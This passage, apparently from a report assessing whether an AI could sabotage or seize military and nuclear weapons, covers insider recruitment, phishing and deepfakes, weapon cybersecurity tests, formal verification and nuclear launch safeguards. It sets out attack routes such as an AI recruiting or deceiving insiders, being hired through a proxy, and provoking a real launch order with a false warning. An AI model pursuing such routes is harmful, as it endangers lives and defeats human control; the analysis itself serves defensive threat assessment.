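| Deceived | Carries in anything that looks like ordinary work | Believes it is genuine | Only what ordinary-looking work can cause | Has no guilt to hide, but may mention it to a colleague |
| Careless | Leaves a path open by chance | Skips the scan | None without an attacker | Overlooks signs of trouble |

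All of these people except the careless technician could also act on a night the attacker chooses. Stuxnet's makers had to write their schedule into the code, but an attacker with a helper can phone them when it is time to act. People are therefore the indirect channel that best suits the strong form of the claim, as long as the attacker can find a helper with the right access.

Carelessness is more common than malice, and an attacker can sometimes predict it. Bunn and Sagan describe a Russian nuclear institute with two radiation monitors outside its vault, one more sensitive than the other. Staff turned off the sensitive one every Thursday because work in the building next door kept triggering it, so an insider who wanted to steal uranium would have known which day to do it.

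### Spies and saboteurs

John Walker, a US Navy radioman, sold cipher material to the Soviet Union for nearly 20 years. The FBI caught him in 1985 after his former wife reported him. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001. According to Bunn and Sagan, he searched the bureau's database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him, and avoided moving to jobs that required a lie-detector test. The FBI identified him only after it bought a file about him from a former Russian intelligence officer.

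More recent cases have been shorter and involved less money. Korbein Schultz, an American army intelligence analyst, sent at least 92 sensitive documents, including manuals for intercontinental missiles and the F-22 fighter, to a contact who was probably linked to the Chinese government, according to The Seattle Times' *Ex-Army sergeant gets 7 years for selling military secrets to Chinese conspirator*. He received $42,000 over less than two years, or about $450 a document. In November 2026 another sergeant, Jian Zhao, pleaded guilty to a scheme that had lasted more than three years. JNS's *US Army sergeant pleads guilty in scheme to sell military info* reports that he sold army hard drives for $10,000 and said he didn't know what was on them. Someone willing to take a drive from a base without asking what it holds might also be willing to bring in a drive for someone else.

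In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, Herbig (2017) analysed 209 people who had committed espionage-related offences against the United States since 1947. Of the 67 who began after 1989, 72 per cent passed on information before they were caught. About 60 per cent had volunteered, and foreign intelligence services had recruited only 16 of the rest. Money was the most common motive, followed by loyalty to another country or cause.

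In Herbig's data, the share of spies who were active for five years or more fell from 37 per cent of those who began before 1980 to 18 per cent of those who began after 1989. Herbig calls the trend heartening, but the data may overstate it. They end in 2015, so they leave out anyone who began in 2005, for example, and was still undetected by then.

All five types of offence in Herbig's study involve passing on information or technology, so the study cannot show how common sabotage is. But public cases of insiders sabotaging weapons for a foreign power are rare compared with cases of leaking. This is unsurprising because a spy can copy documents for years without anyone noticing, while a saboteur usually triggers an investigation the first time. Stolen manuals can still help a saboteur later.

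Insiders have damaged weapons for reasons of their own. In 2012 a painter at a naval shipyard in Maine set fire to the nuclear-powered submarine USS Miami because he wanted to leave work early. The US Navy decided that repairs would cost too much and scrapped it. Bunn and Sagan also list sabotage at civilian nuclear plants, including a case in which a worker at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania allegedly put a virus into its control system to show that security needed improving. None of these people needed a foreign recruiter, and an AI could probably have made them more dangerous only by finding them and telling them what to break.

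Coercion was a main motive for only five of the 68 people in Herbig's data who began spying before 1980, and for nobody who began later. But Bunn and Sagan cite a study of major crimes that found coercion frequently worked. The difference may be that a threat has to hold for years to keep someone spying but for only one night in a bank robbery, and sabotage is more like the robbery.

### Screening and monitoring

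Armed forces check people's backgrounds before giving them a *clearance*, which is permission to see secrets up to a certain level. Under the *need-to-know* rule, a cleared person may still see only what their job requires. The technician at the air base might be allowed to load maps but not to read the routes.

People who handle American nuclear weapons, their command and control systems, or certain related materials also have to pass the Personnel Reliability Program, according to President and the Bomb's *DOD Instruction 5210.42* (2017). ClearanceJobs (2025) quotes the criteria, which include emotional stability, sound judgment, allegiance to the United States and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". Commanders can remove someone who stops meeting them.

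Checks on people with authorised access have often failed. Herbert Abrams, a Stanford physician who studied the US military's Personnel Reliability Program for nuclear weapons staff, found that it disqualified between 2.5 and 5 per cent of its certified members each year from 1975 to 1990. This is evidence that the programme catches unsuitable people, but also that thousands of them had passed the first screening. Later failures were discovered by other means. In 2014 the US Air Force found that dozens of missile officers in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests, but only because it was investigating drug use.

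Monitoring is meant to catch people who change after they are hired. In 2011, after the soldier Chelsea Manning leaked hundreds of thousands of documents, President Obama ordered agencies to set up insider threat programmes in Executive Order 13587. The National Insider Threat Task Force (2024) has since helped many of them do so. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* advises organisations to learn what behaviour is normal on their networks, so that unusual behaviour stands out, and to watch administrators especially closely.

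Organisations often notice warning signs about an insider but fail to act on them. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who had sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure. Of these insiders, 97 per cent had worried colleagues or supervisors beforehand, but the organisations had ignored the signs. Jack Teixeira, a technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, is a more recent example. His superiors caught him looking at intelligence he had no need to see and warned him more than once, but he kept his access. In April 2023, documents he had posted in an online chat group spread across the internet.

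The study behind the 97 per cent figure looked only at people who had committed sabotage, so the figure doesn't show that worrying behaviour predicts it. If one employee in 10,000 is a saboteur and 5 per cent of the others also worry their colleagues at some point, an organisation of 10,000 would have one saboteur and about 500 harmless employees who had caused concern. Investigating all of them would be slow and unpopular.

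### The two-person rule

Armed forces don't rely on one person's honesty for the most dangerous work. The US Department of Defense requires at least two authorised people to be present during almost any operation with a nuclear weapon. Each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong, so a guard who watches without that knowledge would not count.

Suppose an attacker has a 0.01 chance of subverting any one person. If the attacker must subvert two people, and they fail independently, the chance of success is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. But if a forged order that fools one person also fools the other, the chance is about 0.01, and the second person adds almost no protection.

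Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Reliability engineers, who have the same problem with backup pumps and generators, use a simple approximation:

P ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Here p is the chance that one person fails and β is the share of those failures that affect both people at once. With p at 0.01, the results are:

| Share of failures that affect both (β) | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
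| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 per cent | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 10 per cent | About 1 in 900 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

Even a small share of failures that affect everyone at once removes most of the benefit of requiring a second person, and adding more people doesn't restore it. If 10 per cent of failures are shared in this way, a third person reduces the chance that everyone fails only from about 1 in 900 to about 1 in 1,000. Giving the second person a separate way to check the order, such as a call to headquarters on a different line, would help more.

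A rule requiring two people to act together can fail if both are coerced or collude. In 2004 robbers stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where opening the vault required two managers. Bunn and Sagan describe how the robbers dressed as policemen to get into both managers' homes, then took their families hostage. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, about 10 per cent of insider crimes involved more than one insider.

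One person's carelessness can also lead others to skip their own checks. In August 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several crews should have checked the missiles, but each relied on the one before, and nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours.

The two-person rule also doesn't cover many ordinary military computers, which have only one administrator. It began as a safeguard for nuclear weapons and cipher keys. The NSA announced a two-person rule for its own administrators in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a contractor who did such work, copied a huge number of secret files by himself.

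### Experiments on AI persuasion

An AI with only digital access would have to influence people mainly by writing or talking to them. The best evidence of how well current models can do this comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Across its four experiments, 6,923 people had text conversations with either an AI or a human persuader without being told which.

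In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for an assigned position on a British political issue, and participants rated their attitude from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional charity fundraisers. They could prepare and compete for £1,000 bonuses. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

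Across the first two experiments, the AI models moved attitudes by about 14 points compared with the control group. They beat the debaters by 6 points. After practising against the AI and reviewing their results, the debaters still lost by about 4 points. In the third experiment, the AI models beat the fundraisers by about 6 points.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote messages of about 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were also more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and participants mostly could not tell when a persuader was wrong.

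The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a fundraiser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers gave participants in the donation experiment another £1 about four and a half months later and found no lasting effect from either the AI or the fundraisers.

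### From persuasion to recruitment

Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether AI could beat experts at persuading members of the public. Nobody in their experiments tried to persuade an expert to betray a secret. Their participants had volunteered to talk to a stranger and lost at most a pound by changing their minds. A technician who agrees to load a doctored disc risks prison, works under monitoring and probably has a duty to report suspicious contacts.

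The AI won in the experiments by supplying more facts more quickly, which may also be the wrong strength for recruiting an insider. The people in Herbig's study mostly acted for money or out of loyalty, resentment or a wish to please someone, so a recruiter would gain little from giving them more facts. Patience and flattery would probably matter more, and the experiments didn't test either over a period of months.

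Still, real recruiters already do much of their work by text. Schultz's contact approached him soon after he received his top secret clearance. Israel National News' *IDF soldier jailed five years for contact with Iranian agent* reports that an Israeli soldier took paid filming jobs from an Iranian agent in 2025 after receiving messages on Telegram. The case also shows why recruiting by text is unreliable. The soldier sent only videos of missile strikes and interceptions, passed on nothing classified, and then reported himself because the pressure was so great.

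An FBI operation came close to testing online recruitment. As Herbig recounts, Robert Hoffman, a recently retired US Navy submarine specialist, had boasted on social media about a trip to Belarus. An undercover agent answered his online advertisement for companionship and courted him for five months, mostly over the internet. The FBI then sent him a letter from an invented Russian called Vladimir. Within hours, Hoffman agreed to help, and he later left secrets on memory sticks in a hollow tree.

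An AI could have written nearly all of those messages, though it would have needed a person for the dates. But the FBI had picked Hoffman because he already looked willing, so his quick agreement is weak evidence of how an average sailor would respond. It better illustrates how useful it is to know whom to approach. An AI that could read millions of social media posts might be good at finding people who look willing.

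An AI could also approach many people with access at once. If each approach had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 approaches would give about a 63 per cent chance of at least one recruit. But some people would report being approached. If people reported 5 per cent of approaches, and the first report led to a warning that ended the campaign, an attacker who approached people one at a time would have only about a 2 per cent chance of finding a recruit before then (0.001 ÷ 0.051). Both rates are invented, but reporting will usually be much more common than treason, so approaching more people helps a recruiter less than the first calculation suggests.

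### Forged messages and voices

Deception avoids much of this problem because it requires no disloyalty. A technician who believes an order comes from the commander doesn't think he is being asked to commit a crime, and may see nothing to report. Deception also works on far more people. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that in controlled tests, between about 9 and 20 per cent of people fall for *phishing*, messages that trick them into clicking a link or giving away a password.

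AI can now write phishing messages about as well as professionals. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI-written messages that seemed to come from inside the organisation worked as well as those written by communications staff. In a smaller 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues, 54 per cent of recipients clicked on links in emails that an AI had researched and written by itself. The rate was the same for emails by human experts and 12 per cent for generic phishing emails.

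If 9 per cent of people fall for a message, sending it to 20 people gives about an 85 per cent chance that at least one does. But reporting limits this too. Verizon's 2024 survey of data breaches found that about 20 per cent of staff reported simulated phishing emails. If 10 per cent fall for a message and 20 per cent report it, the chance that someone falls for it before anyone reports it is about one in three, much higher than the attacker's 2 per cent chance with recruitment.

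Clicking a link is also not enough to compromise a weapon. Browsers block many malicious pages, and an attacker who got past the browser's defences would still have to tamper with the Monday disc or persuade the technician to do something by hand.

Cloned voices and faces could help with the second. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong became suspicious of an email asking for a secret payment. He then joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues, and sent the criminals about $25 million. In 2025 someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages to at least five people, including three foreign ministers. American officials said the attempts failed and were not very sophisticated.

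The fake colleagues at Arup defeated something like a two-person rule, since the employee took their presence as confirmation. A military unit can protect itself with little effort by calling the supposed sender back on a number it already has, or by requiring a code that someone using a cloned voice wouldn't have. Nuclear launch orders carry such codes. Routine maintenance orders may not, and an urgent message late at night can easily lead someone to skip the call.

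Staff may start to ask an AI assistant whether a message is genuine. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* found that AI agents handling email could miss more than 97 per cent of phishing when somebody deliberately gave them bad instructions. If both people under a two-person rule consulted the same assistant, one set of bad instructions could fool them both, and β would be close to 1.

An AI might also get authorised access by being hired. In 2025 Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, an American from Maryland, pleaded guilty to fraud after letting someone in China, apparently a North Korean, do remote programming jobs in his name. One job was for the Federal Aviation Administration, on software that government bodies used to manage sensitive information about national defence. An AI could do the programming and would need only a person like Vong to show an identity card. It could get access to suppliers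 this way more easily than to the planning computer, because someone in China could not have done Vong's work remotely if it had to be done inside a guarded room.

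## How well weapons systems resist attack

An attacker who gets a disc, an update or a helper past an air gap still faces the weapon's own defences. If these are strong, the weapon may reject what the attacker sends, or the crew may notice the attack in time. Tests of American weapons suggest that the defences were often weak and that the people responsible for them often thought otherwise.

### Why weapons are hard to secure

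The fullest public account is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. GAO found that nearly every function of a modern weapon depends on computers, from targeting a missile to maintaining a pilot's oxygen supply. Most of these are *embedded* computers, small machines inside the equipment that each do a fixed job. They often lack the memory and processing power to run security software, and nobody sits in front of them to notice odd behaviour. An aircrew also can't simply restart an infected computer, as an office might restart a mail server, because the aircraft's computers have to keep working until it lands.

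Weapons also stay in service much longer than office computers. Boeing built the last B-52H bomber in 1962, and the US Air Force plans to fly the type through the 2050s, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). Engineers keep fitting modern electronics to an airframe that was designed without hacking in mind.

Fixing a known flaw takes a long time. Officials from one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months, because a change to one part of a weapon can disrupt another. Some weapons then have to return to a particular location to be patched. If suppliers issue one relevant patch a month and each takes six months to test, the weapon will have about six known, unfixed flaws at any time, and attackers can study the published patches to find them.

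A planning computer that gets new software once a year gives an attacker far fewer chances to send in a doctored update than one that gets it every week. But slow updates also leave old flaws unfixed, which makes the rest of the attack easier once the attacker is inside.

Many companies contribute to each weapon, and the government doesn't always know what they have put in it. Pentagon officials told GAO that programme offices might not know which industrial control systems (computers that run equipment such as engines and valves) their weapons contained. Testers had to exclude part of one system because it ran on the contractor's own network.

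GAO said that weapons with no direct internet connection still have less obvious ways in, such as radio and radar receivers, and that an attacker might reach even an air-gapped system through a USB device or a disc. It was responding to several programme officials who argued that weapons were safer than other systems because they typically had no direct connection to the internet. Some weapons aren't air-gapped, because they connect to other equipment, such as electrical systems, that may connect to the internet.

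### What testers achieved

GAO reviewed the results of security tests that the Pentagon ran on selected weapons between 2012 and 2017. Nearly all the major weapons programmes that went through operational testing in those years had flaws that could have stopped the weapon from doing its job.

The testers mostly used simple methods. In one case, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Other teams looked up the commercial software's default passwords on the internet, which nobody had changed. One team could see the operators' screens in real time and interfere with the system as they worked. Another made a message appear telling users to insert two quarters to continue.

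A Pentagon test official objected that the nine seconds meant little, because a determined enemy could spend months on a password. The objection is fair, since a password that lasts two days is hardly better against such an enemy. But the speed suggests that an attacker might not have needed much skill.

Operators often failed to detect the attacks. One test team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing, and another went unnoticed even though it deliberately made its activity easy to detect. When a team forced one system to restart, the operators didn't suspect an attack because the system often crashed. In another test, the alarm correctly detected the intruders, but it was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it.

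Some weapons did better. One kept out remote attackers but not insiders or people who could physically reach it without permission to use it, such as visitors touring a ship. An attack through the technician with the Monday disc might therefore have succeeded.

Many programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems nobody had tested. They often pointed to the protections they had installed, but one system's limits on what each user could do were easy to bypass. The system sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it.

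Officials whose systems had failed tests sometimes called the tests unrealistic, because the testers had received design details and access that an enemy wouldn't have. The test organisations and the NSA disagreed, saying that real attackers have more time and money than testers, and that the extra help partly makes up for this. Some programmes also failed to act on the results. By the time of one repeat test, the programme had fixed only one of 20 flaws from the previous test, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again.

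### How far the results apply

The weapons were still in development, so their makers could still fix the flaws before the weapons entered service. GAO did not name the weapons in its examples or explain how their flaws worked, because those details are classified. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a given flaw would have disabled a radar or only a maintenance screen. GAO interviewed nine programme offices, which it chose for variety rather than as a representative sample.

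Other limits of the tests probably made the weapons look safer than they were. Most tests lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The testers generally imitated attackers of low to moderate skill and looked for the easiest way in, so they would have missed other flaws. They generally didn't attack industrial control systems, and the tests didn't cover counterfeit parts.

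The tests may overstate or understate the danger, depending on the attacker. A state with stolen designs and an agent at the base could probably do more than the testers did. An AI with only digital access might match the testers once inside, but it would first have to get in, whereas testers can start with a connection that their hosts provide. The results are therefore strong evidence about the third condition, what the weapon accepts, and about part of the fifth, whether anyone notices the intrusion. They are much weaker evidence about the first two, whether a path exists and whether the attacker can reach it.

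### Contracts and later tests

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021), a follow-up with the same title, found that programmes were doing or planning more security testing during development than earlier ones had. It also looked at contracts, because the companies that build the weapons have to deliver only what they have agreed to. Three of the five programmes it examined had signed contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. According to GAO, some added vague ones later. Changing a signed contract can mean paying the company more and giving it extra time, so a programme that leaves out security requirements at the start has a reason not to add them later.

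The Air Force already had guidance for all its programmes on how to write such requirements, and the Army published its own in 2022. In March 2024 the Navy was still working on new instructions for itself and the Marine Corps.

More recent results are mixed. The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), judges whether weapons are *survivable*, meaning they can do their job under attack, including cyberattack. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rates 6 of 12 systems as survivable, compared with 40 of 132 (30 per cent) over the previous nine years. Most of the shortfalls in 2025 came from vulnerability to cyberattack.

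Twelve systems are too few to show that the rise from 30 per cent to half is a trend. If the true rate were still 30 per cent, six or more of the twelve would pass by chance in about one year in eight. The office also tests different weapons each year, so the 2025 group may have been easier to protect. Its testers still faced some of the limits that GAO described in 2018, including networks they were not allowed to attack.

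GAO's 2026 assessment suggests that programmes are testing cybersecurity later. Fewer major programmes than the year before completed important cybersecurity assessments ahead of the stages of development that those assessments should inform. Among programmes on a faster route meant to take five years, only 4 of 19 had done the recommended assessments in time or planned to, compared with 3 of 12 a year earlier. The B-52's new engines and new radar will each have two important security tests after production has begun, when flaws cost more to fix. These figures measure only when programmes test, and a weapon tested late may still be secure.

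Most programmes also had no plan for *zero trust*, an approach in which a system checks every user and device, even those already inside its network. Some said this was because their weapon had no network connection, much as officials had told GAO in 2018. But a weapon without a network connection can still be attacked in other ways.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep staff cuts at the test office in May 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), GAO found that the cuts limit how deeply and widely the office can oversee weapons. Some of the remaining staff now cover more programmes, often outside their field. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" (quoted in Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*), but did not identify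 any that had.

### The helicopter that testers couldn't take over

Between 2012 and 2017, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to find out whether engineers could build vehicles that resist skilled hackers. Its main method was *formal verification*, which means mathematically proving that software meets its specification.

One of the vehicles was Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers rebuilt parts of its software around seL4, a *microkernel*. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that allocates memory and processor time and controls which programs may communicate. Using seL4, the engineers could divide the computer into compartments. For example, camera software might run in one compartment and the software that communicates with the flight controls in another, and the two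 could exchange only the messages that the design allows.

In 2015 a red team tried to take over the helicopter. Kevin Hartnett reported in *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (*Quanta Magazine*, 2016) that the team had six weeks, more access to the computers than a real attacker could expect, and control of one part of the system from the start. Kathleen Fisher, who had set up the programme at DARPA, told Hartnett that the team could not break out of that part or disrupt the helicopter's operation.

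A second test more closely resembled the earlier attacks that crossed air gaps. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Gerwin Klein and colleagues, 2018) describes a flight in Arizona in February 2017, with a safety pilot on board. Malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick inserted during maintenance attacked the mission computer during the flight. The attacks took over some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight, and the pilot never had to touch the controls.

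The USB stick attack met the first three of the five conditions, because the stick reached the helicopter and its code ran. It failed at the fourth because code in one compartment couldn't affect the critical parts. Containing malicious code in this way is a realistic aim for a weapon that has to accept outside data, since its owners will never stop every malicious disc.

A six-week test on one helicopter can't show that the design is unbreakable. A better team, or the same team with two years, might have found a way in. But the testers started from a much stronger position than most attackers would, and a proof had ruled out many of the flaws they would normally have looked for. Their failure is therefore better evidence that the design is secure than an ordinary test in which nobody happens to get in.

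### What a machine-checked proof covers

Ordinary testing tries some of the situations a program might meet. A proof covers all of them, as long as its assumptions hold. For seL4, the researchers proceeded roughly as follows:

1. They wrote a specification in formal logic, stating exactly what each operation of the microkernel should do.
2. They described in the same logic what every line of the program does.
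3. They proved that anything the program can do is something the specification allows.
4. A small program called a proof checker confirmed every step, so nobody has to trust the researchers' own reasoning.

Klein and colleagues published the first version of the proof in *seL4* (2009). It covered about 8,700 lines of code and took around 20 person-years, including time spent building tools. The proof rules out classes of common flaws, such as the *buffer overflow*, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory and an attacker can exploit the error to run code. Later proofs showed that, if the owners set the system up correctly, a program in one compartment can't change or read another's data without permission.

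Every such proof rests on assumptions, and an attacker can aim at those instead.

| The proof assumes that | What could make this false |
|---|---|
| The hardware behaves as its manual says | A worn, faulty or altered chip |
| The specification describes what the owners need | A mistake in the specification, which the program then follows perfectly |
| The owners divide the system correctly | A setting that lets the camera talk to the flight controls |
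| The compiler translates the program faithfully | A compiler fault or a trick like Thompson's; for some processors, a further proof checks the binary itself |
| Secrets don't leak through timing | Programs that share a processor and can measure each other's delays |

The first assumption has already failed on ordinary computers. In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014), Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly reading one row of memory could change data in neighbouring rows. This happened in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. No proof about a program can prevent this, because the fault is in the memory.

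Timing leaks are another weakness. In January 2018 researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack that exploit such leaks. To save time, a modern processor often starts work before it knows whether it needs the result, and this can leave traces that another program can detect by timing its own memory access. The main proof that seL4 keeps data confidential does not cover timing leaks. These leaks matter more for espionage than for sabotage because they reveal data without changing it.

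The evidence so far suggests that attackers would do better to look for flaws in the assumptions behind the proofs than in the proofs themselves. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), by Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, examined three verified systems for coordinating groups of computers. It found 16 bugs, some serious, and traced them to broken assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code.

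A proof also doesn't stop spoofing or misuse by insiders. Perfectly verified software may steer a weapon into a hillside if it receives a false satellite position, and it will carry out commands from an authorised operator who has been bribed or fooled.

### Where verified software is in use

Verified software is already common in a few narrow roles. Chrome and Firefox, for example, include verified cryptographic code, so many people use it every day.

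Military uses are fewer and mostly involve keeping data of different classifications apart. In 2005 the NSA certified the AAMP7G, a Rockwell Collins processor, after engineers proved that it keeps programs separate. The company used it in a cross-domain guard. Australia's defence scientists have used seL4 in a device that shows networks of different classifications on one screen.

Weapons more often contain software whose security has weaker mathematical proof behind it. The F-35 fighter uses INTEGRITY-178B, an operating system that received one of the highest security ratings of its kind in 2008. The evaluation included a machine-checked proof about a mathematical model of the system's core. People compared the model with the code by hand, so they could have missed a mistake that a proof about the code would have caught.

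Nobody has publicly described a fielded weapon in which proofs cover all the critical code. One reason is the amount of work required. The F-35 has about 8 million lines of software, roughly 900 times as many as seL4. At the rate of the original seL4 proof, verifying all of it would take about 18,000 person-years. HACMS avoided most of that kind of work by verifying the isolation between compartments and a few critical parts, and leaving the ordinary software inside the compartments unverified. DARPA has since started another programme, PROVERS, to make the method usable by engineers who aren't experts in proof.

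### Old weapons and new ones

Few American weapons now in service are likely to be hardened in design, testing and operation alike. Until about 2014, the Pentagon paid little attention to cybersecurity when buying weapons, and GAO concluded that it probably had a generation of systems designed without enough protection against cyberattack. In 2015 the Pentagon began to require new weapons to keep working under such attacks. According to GAO, major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver anything, so a weapon that entered development under the new rules would typically arrive in 2027 or later.

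One test of older equipment produced results much like those in GAO's review. In August 2019 Joseph Marks reported in *The Washington Post* that seven hackers, working with the Air Force's permission, had found serious flaws in a device that collects data from the F-15 fighter's cameras and sensors in flight. The Air Force had tried and failed to fix some of these flaws after an earlier test. The hackers had the device in front of them, so they had already met the first two conditions. Marks did not report that they could have controlled the aircraft.

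Old weapons are in some ways easier to defend. An old weapon may have few connections and run software on a processor that hardly anyone still understands, which makes the fourth condition harder to meet for an attacker without the manuals. Its functions may also have mechanical backups. Upgrades can remove these advantages by adding radios, data links and commercial software. A new weapon has more code and more connections to defend, but its designers can build in compartments from the start.

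Armed forces also use old and new systems together, so a well-protected new one may depend on data from a badly protected old one. If the air base bought a planning computer with verified software but kept preparing the Monday disc on a ten-year-old office machine, an attacker could still alter the maps before they reached the planning computer.

The best protection probably belongs to small parts of the arsenal, such as cipher equipment and the locks on nuclear weapons, which governments have treated as targets for decades. Governments also publish the least about these parts, so outsiders have the least test evidence for the systems most likely to be hardened. Almost all other public evidence concerns American weapons, because few other countries release test results. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging whether Russian or Chinese weapons are better protected, since those countries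 may have many failed tests they haven't published.

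## Nuclear weapons: what access would and would not allow

Malicious code at a nuclear missile base might only delay a delivery of spare parts, or it might help to start a war. The outcome depends on the fourth condition, turning access into military effect. This is unusually hard with nuclear weapons because their designers have spent more than sixty years trying to ensure that no single fault, person or message can fire one.

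The designers also have to make sure that the weapons work. Nuclear weapons must always fire when a legitimate leader orders it and never fire otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). The two aims conflict because each extra lock makes an unauthorised launch harder but gives a fault or a saboteur another way to stop an authorised one.

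An attacker could try to cause an unauthorised launch, block a launch, create a false warning of attack, delay or cut off communication, or undermine confidence in the arsenal. An unauthorised launch is probably by far the hardest of these to achieve, though it is often what people who worry about hacked nuclear weapons have in mind.

### Codes, keys and crews

In every known case, a leader who wants to launch a nuclear missile must send the order down a human chain of command, as Lin explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. The chain is supposed to deliver a genuine order and prevent a launch without one. The American arrangements are the best documented.

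An American order to launch nuclear weapons starts with the president, who proves his identity with a code on a card. Officers then send the launch crews a short coded message, and each crew compares part of it with a sealed code from a locked safe. An AI therefore could not fool a crew just by imitating the president's voice.

Many American weapons also have a *permissive action link*, a coded lock inside the weapon that prevents it from arming until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting these locks in the 1960s, partly because it kept many weapons at allied bases in Europe. Later models disable the weapon after a few wrong guesses. If a random code has six digits and the lock allows ten tries, a thief, however capable, has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing it. Long-range missiles on land and in submarines depend on codes outside the warhead, which crews receive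 only with the launch order.

A code works only if people keep it secret. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of nuclear policy, said that the Air Force kept the code for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code.

Two officers staff each underground launch centre for Minuteman missiles. They have to turn their switches at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally crews in two centres must do this before a missile launches, and the crew in a third centre can halt an unexpected attempt if they notice it. The crews train to carry out valid orders quickly, so they are more likely to catch a faulty order than to question a properly authenticated one.

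The United States uses two kinds of warning sensor to guard against false alarms. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars detect the missiles themselves some minutes later. An odd reflection of sunlight may cause a false alarm from a satellite, but it won't appear on radar.

| Effect | Main safeguards | How much must go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised launch | Order codes, weapon locks, two crews | Nearly all of these, for the same weapon, at the same time |
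| Blocked launch | Submarines, bombers and land-based missiles with separate equipment | One shared fault for a group of missiles; many unrelated faults for the whole arsenal |
| False warning | Two kinds of sensor, and officers who question them | Both kinds of sensor, or a computer that combines their data, and then the officers' judgement |
| Delayed or lost communication | Cables, satellites, several kinds of radio, aircraft | Every channel for a complete loss; the fastest ones for a delay of minutes |
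| Loss of confidence | Quick, trusted tests; forces of different designs | One convincing discovery, or perhaps a rumour |

### Genuine orders given for false reasons

Defeating one safeguard against launch usually gives an attacker little help with the others. In *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked*, a 2017 *New York Times* article, Blair wrote that in the mid-1990s the Pentagon discovered a serious flaw that could have let outsiders take control of a radio transmitter the Navy used to send launch orders to submarines. Officials he interviewed said the Navy then told crews not to act on an unexpected order unless a second source confirmed it. Even before that change, controlling the transmitter would not by itself have given an attacker the codes.

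These safeguards test whether an order is genuine, but not whether the president had good reasons for it. The two-person rule does not apply to the US president, who can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. An attacker who convinced the president that missiles were on their way would not have to steal a code or fool a crew. The most plausible way for an attacker outside the chain of command to cause a nuclear launch is therefore to create a false warning that leads to a properly authorised order.

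### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact for nearly an hour with 50 Minuteman missiles, a ninth of the country's land-based force. The base's launch centres take turns checking on the missiles, and Marc Ambinder reported in *The Atlantic* that a computer in one centre had begun sending signals out of turn. These interfered with the other centres' checks, and more and more missiles returned errors. The crews took all five centres offline and restarted them one by one.

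The Air Force traced the fault to a badly installed circuit card and found no sign of an attack. It said it could still have launched the missiles using separate equipment carried on aircraft. Some 400 other land-based missiles, the submarines and the bombers were unaffected. But Blair pointed out that the crews in the launch centres could not have seen or stopped an attempt to fire the missiles during the outage, and that at first nobody could rule out a hacker.

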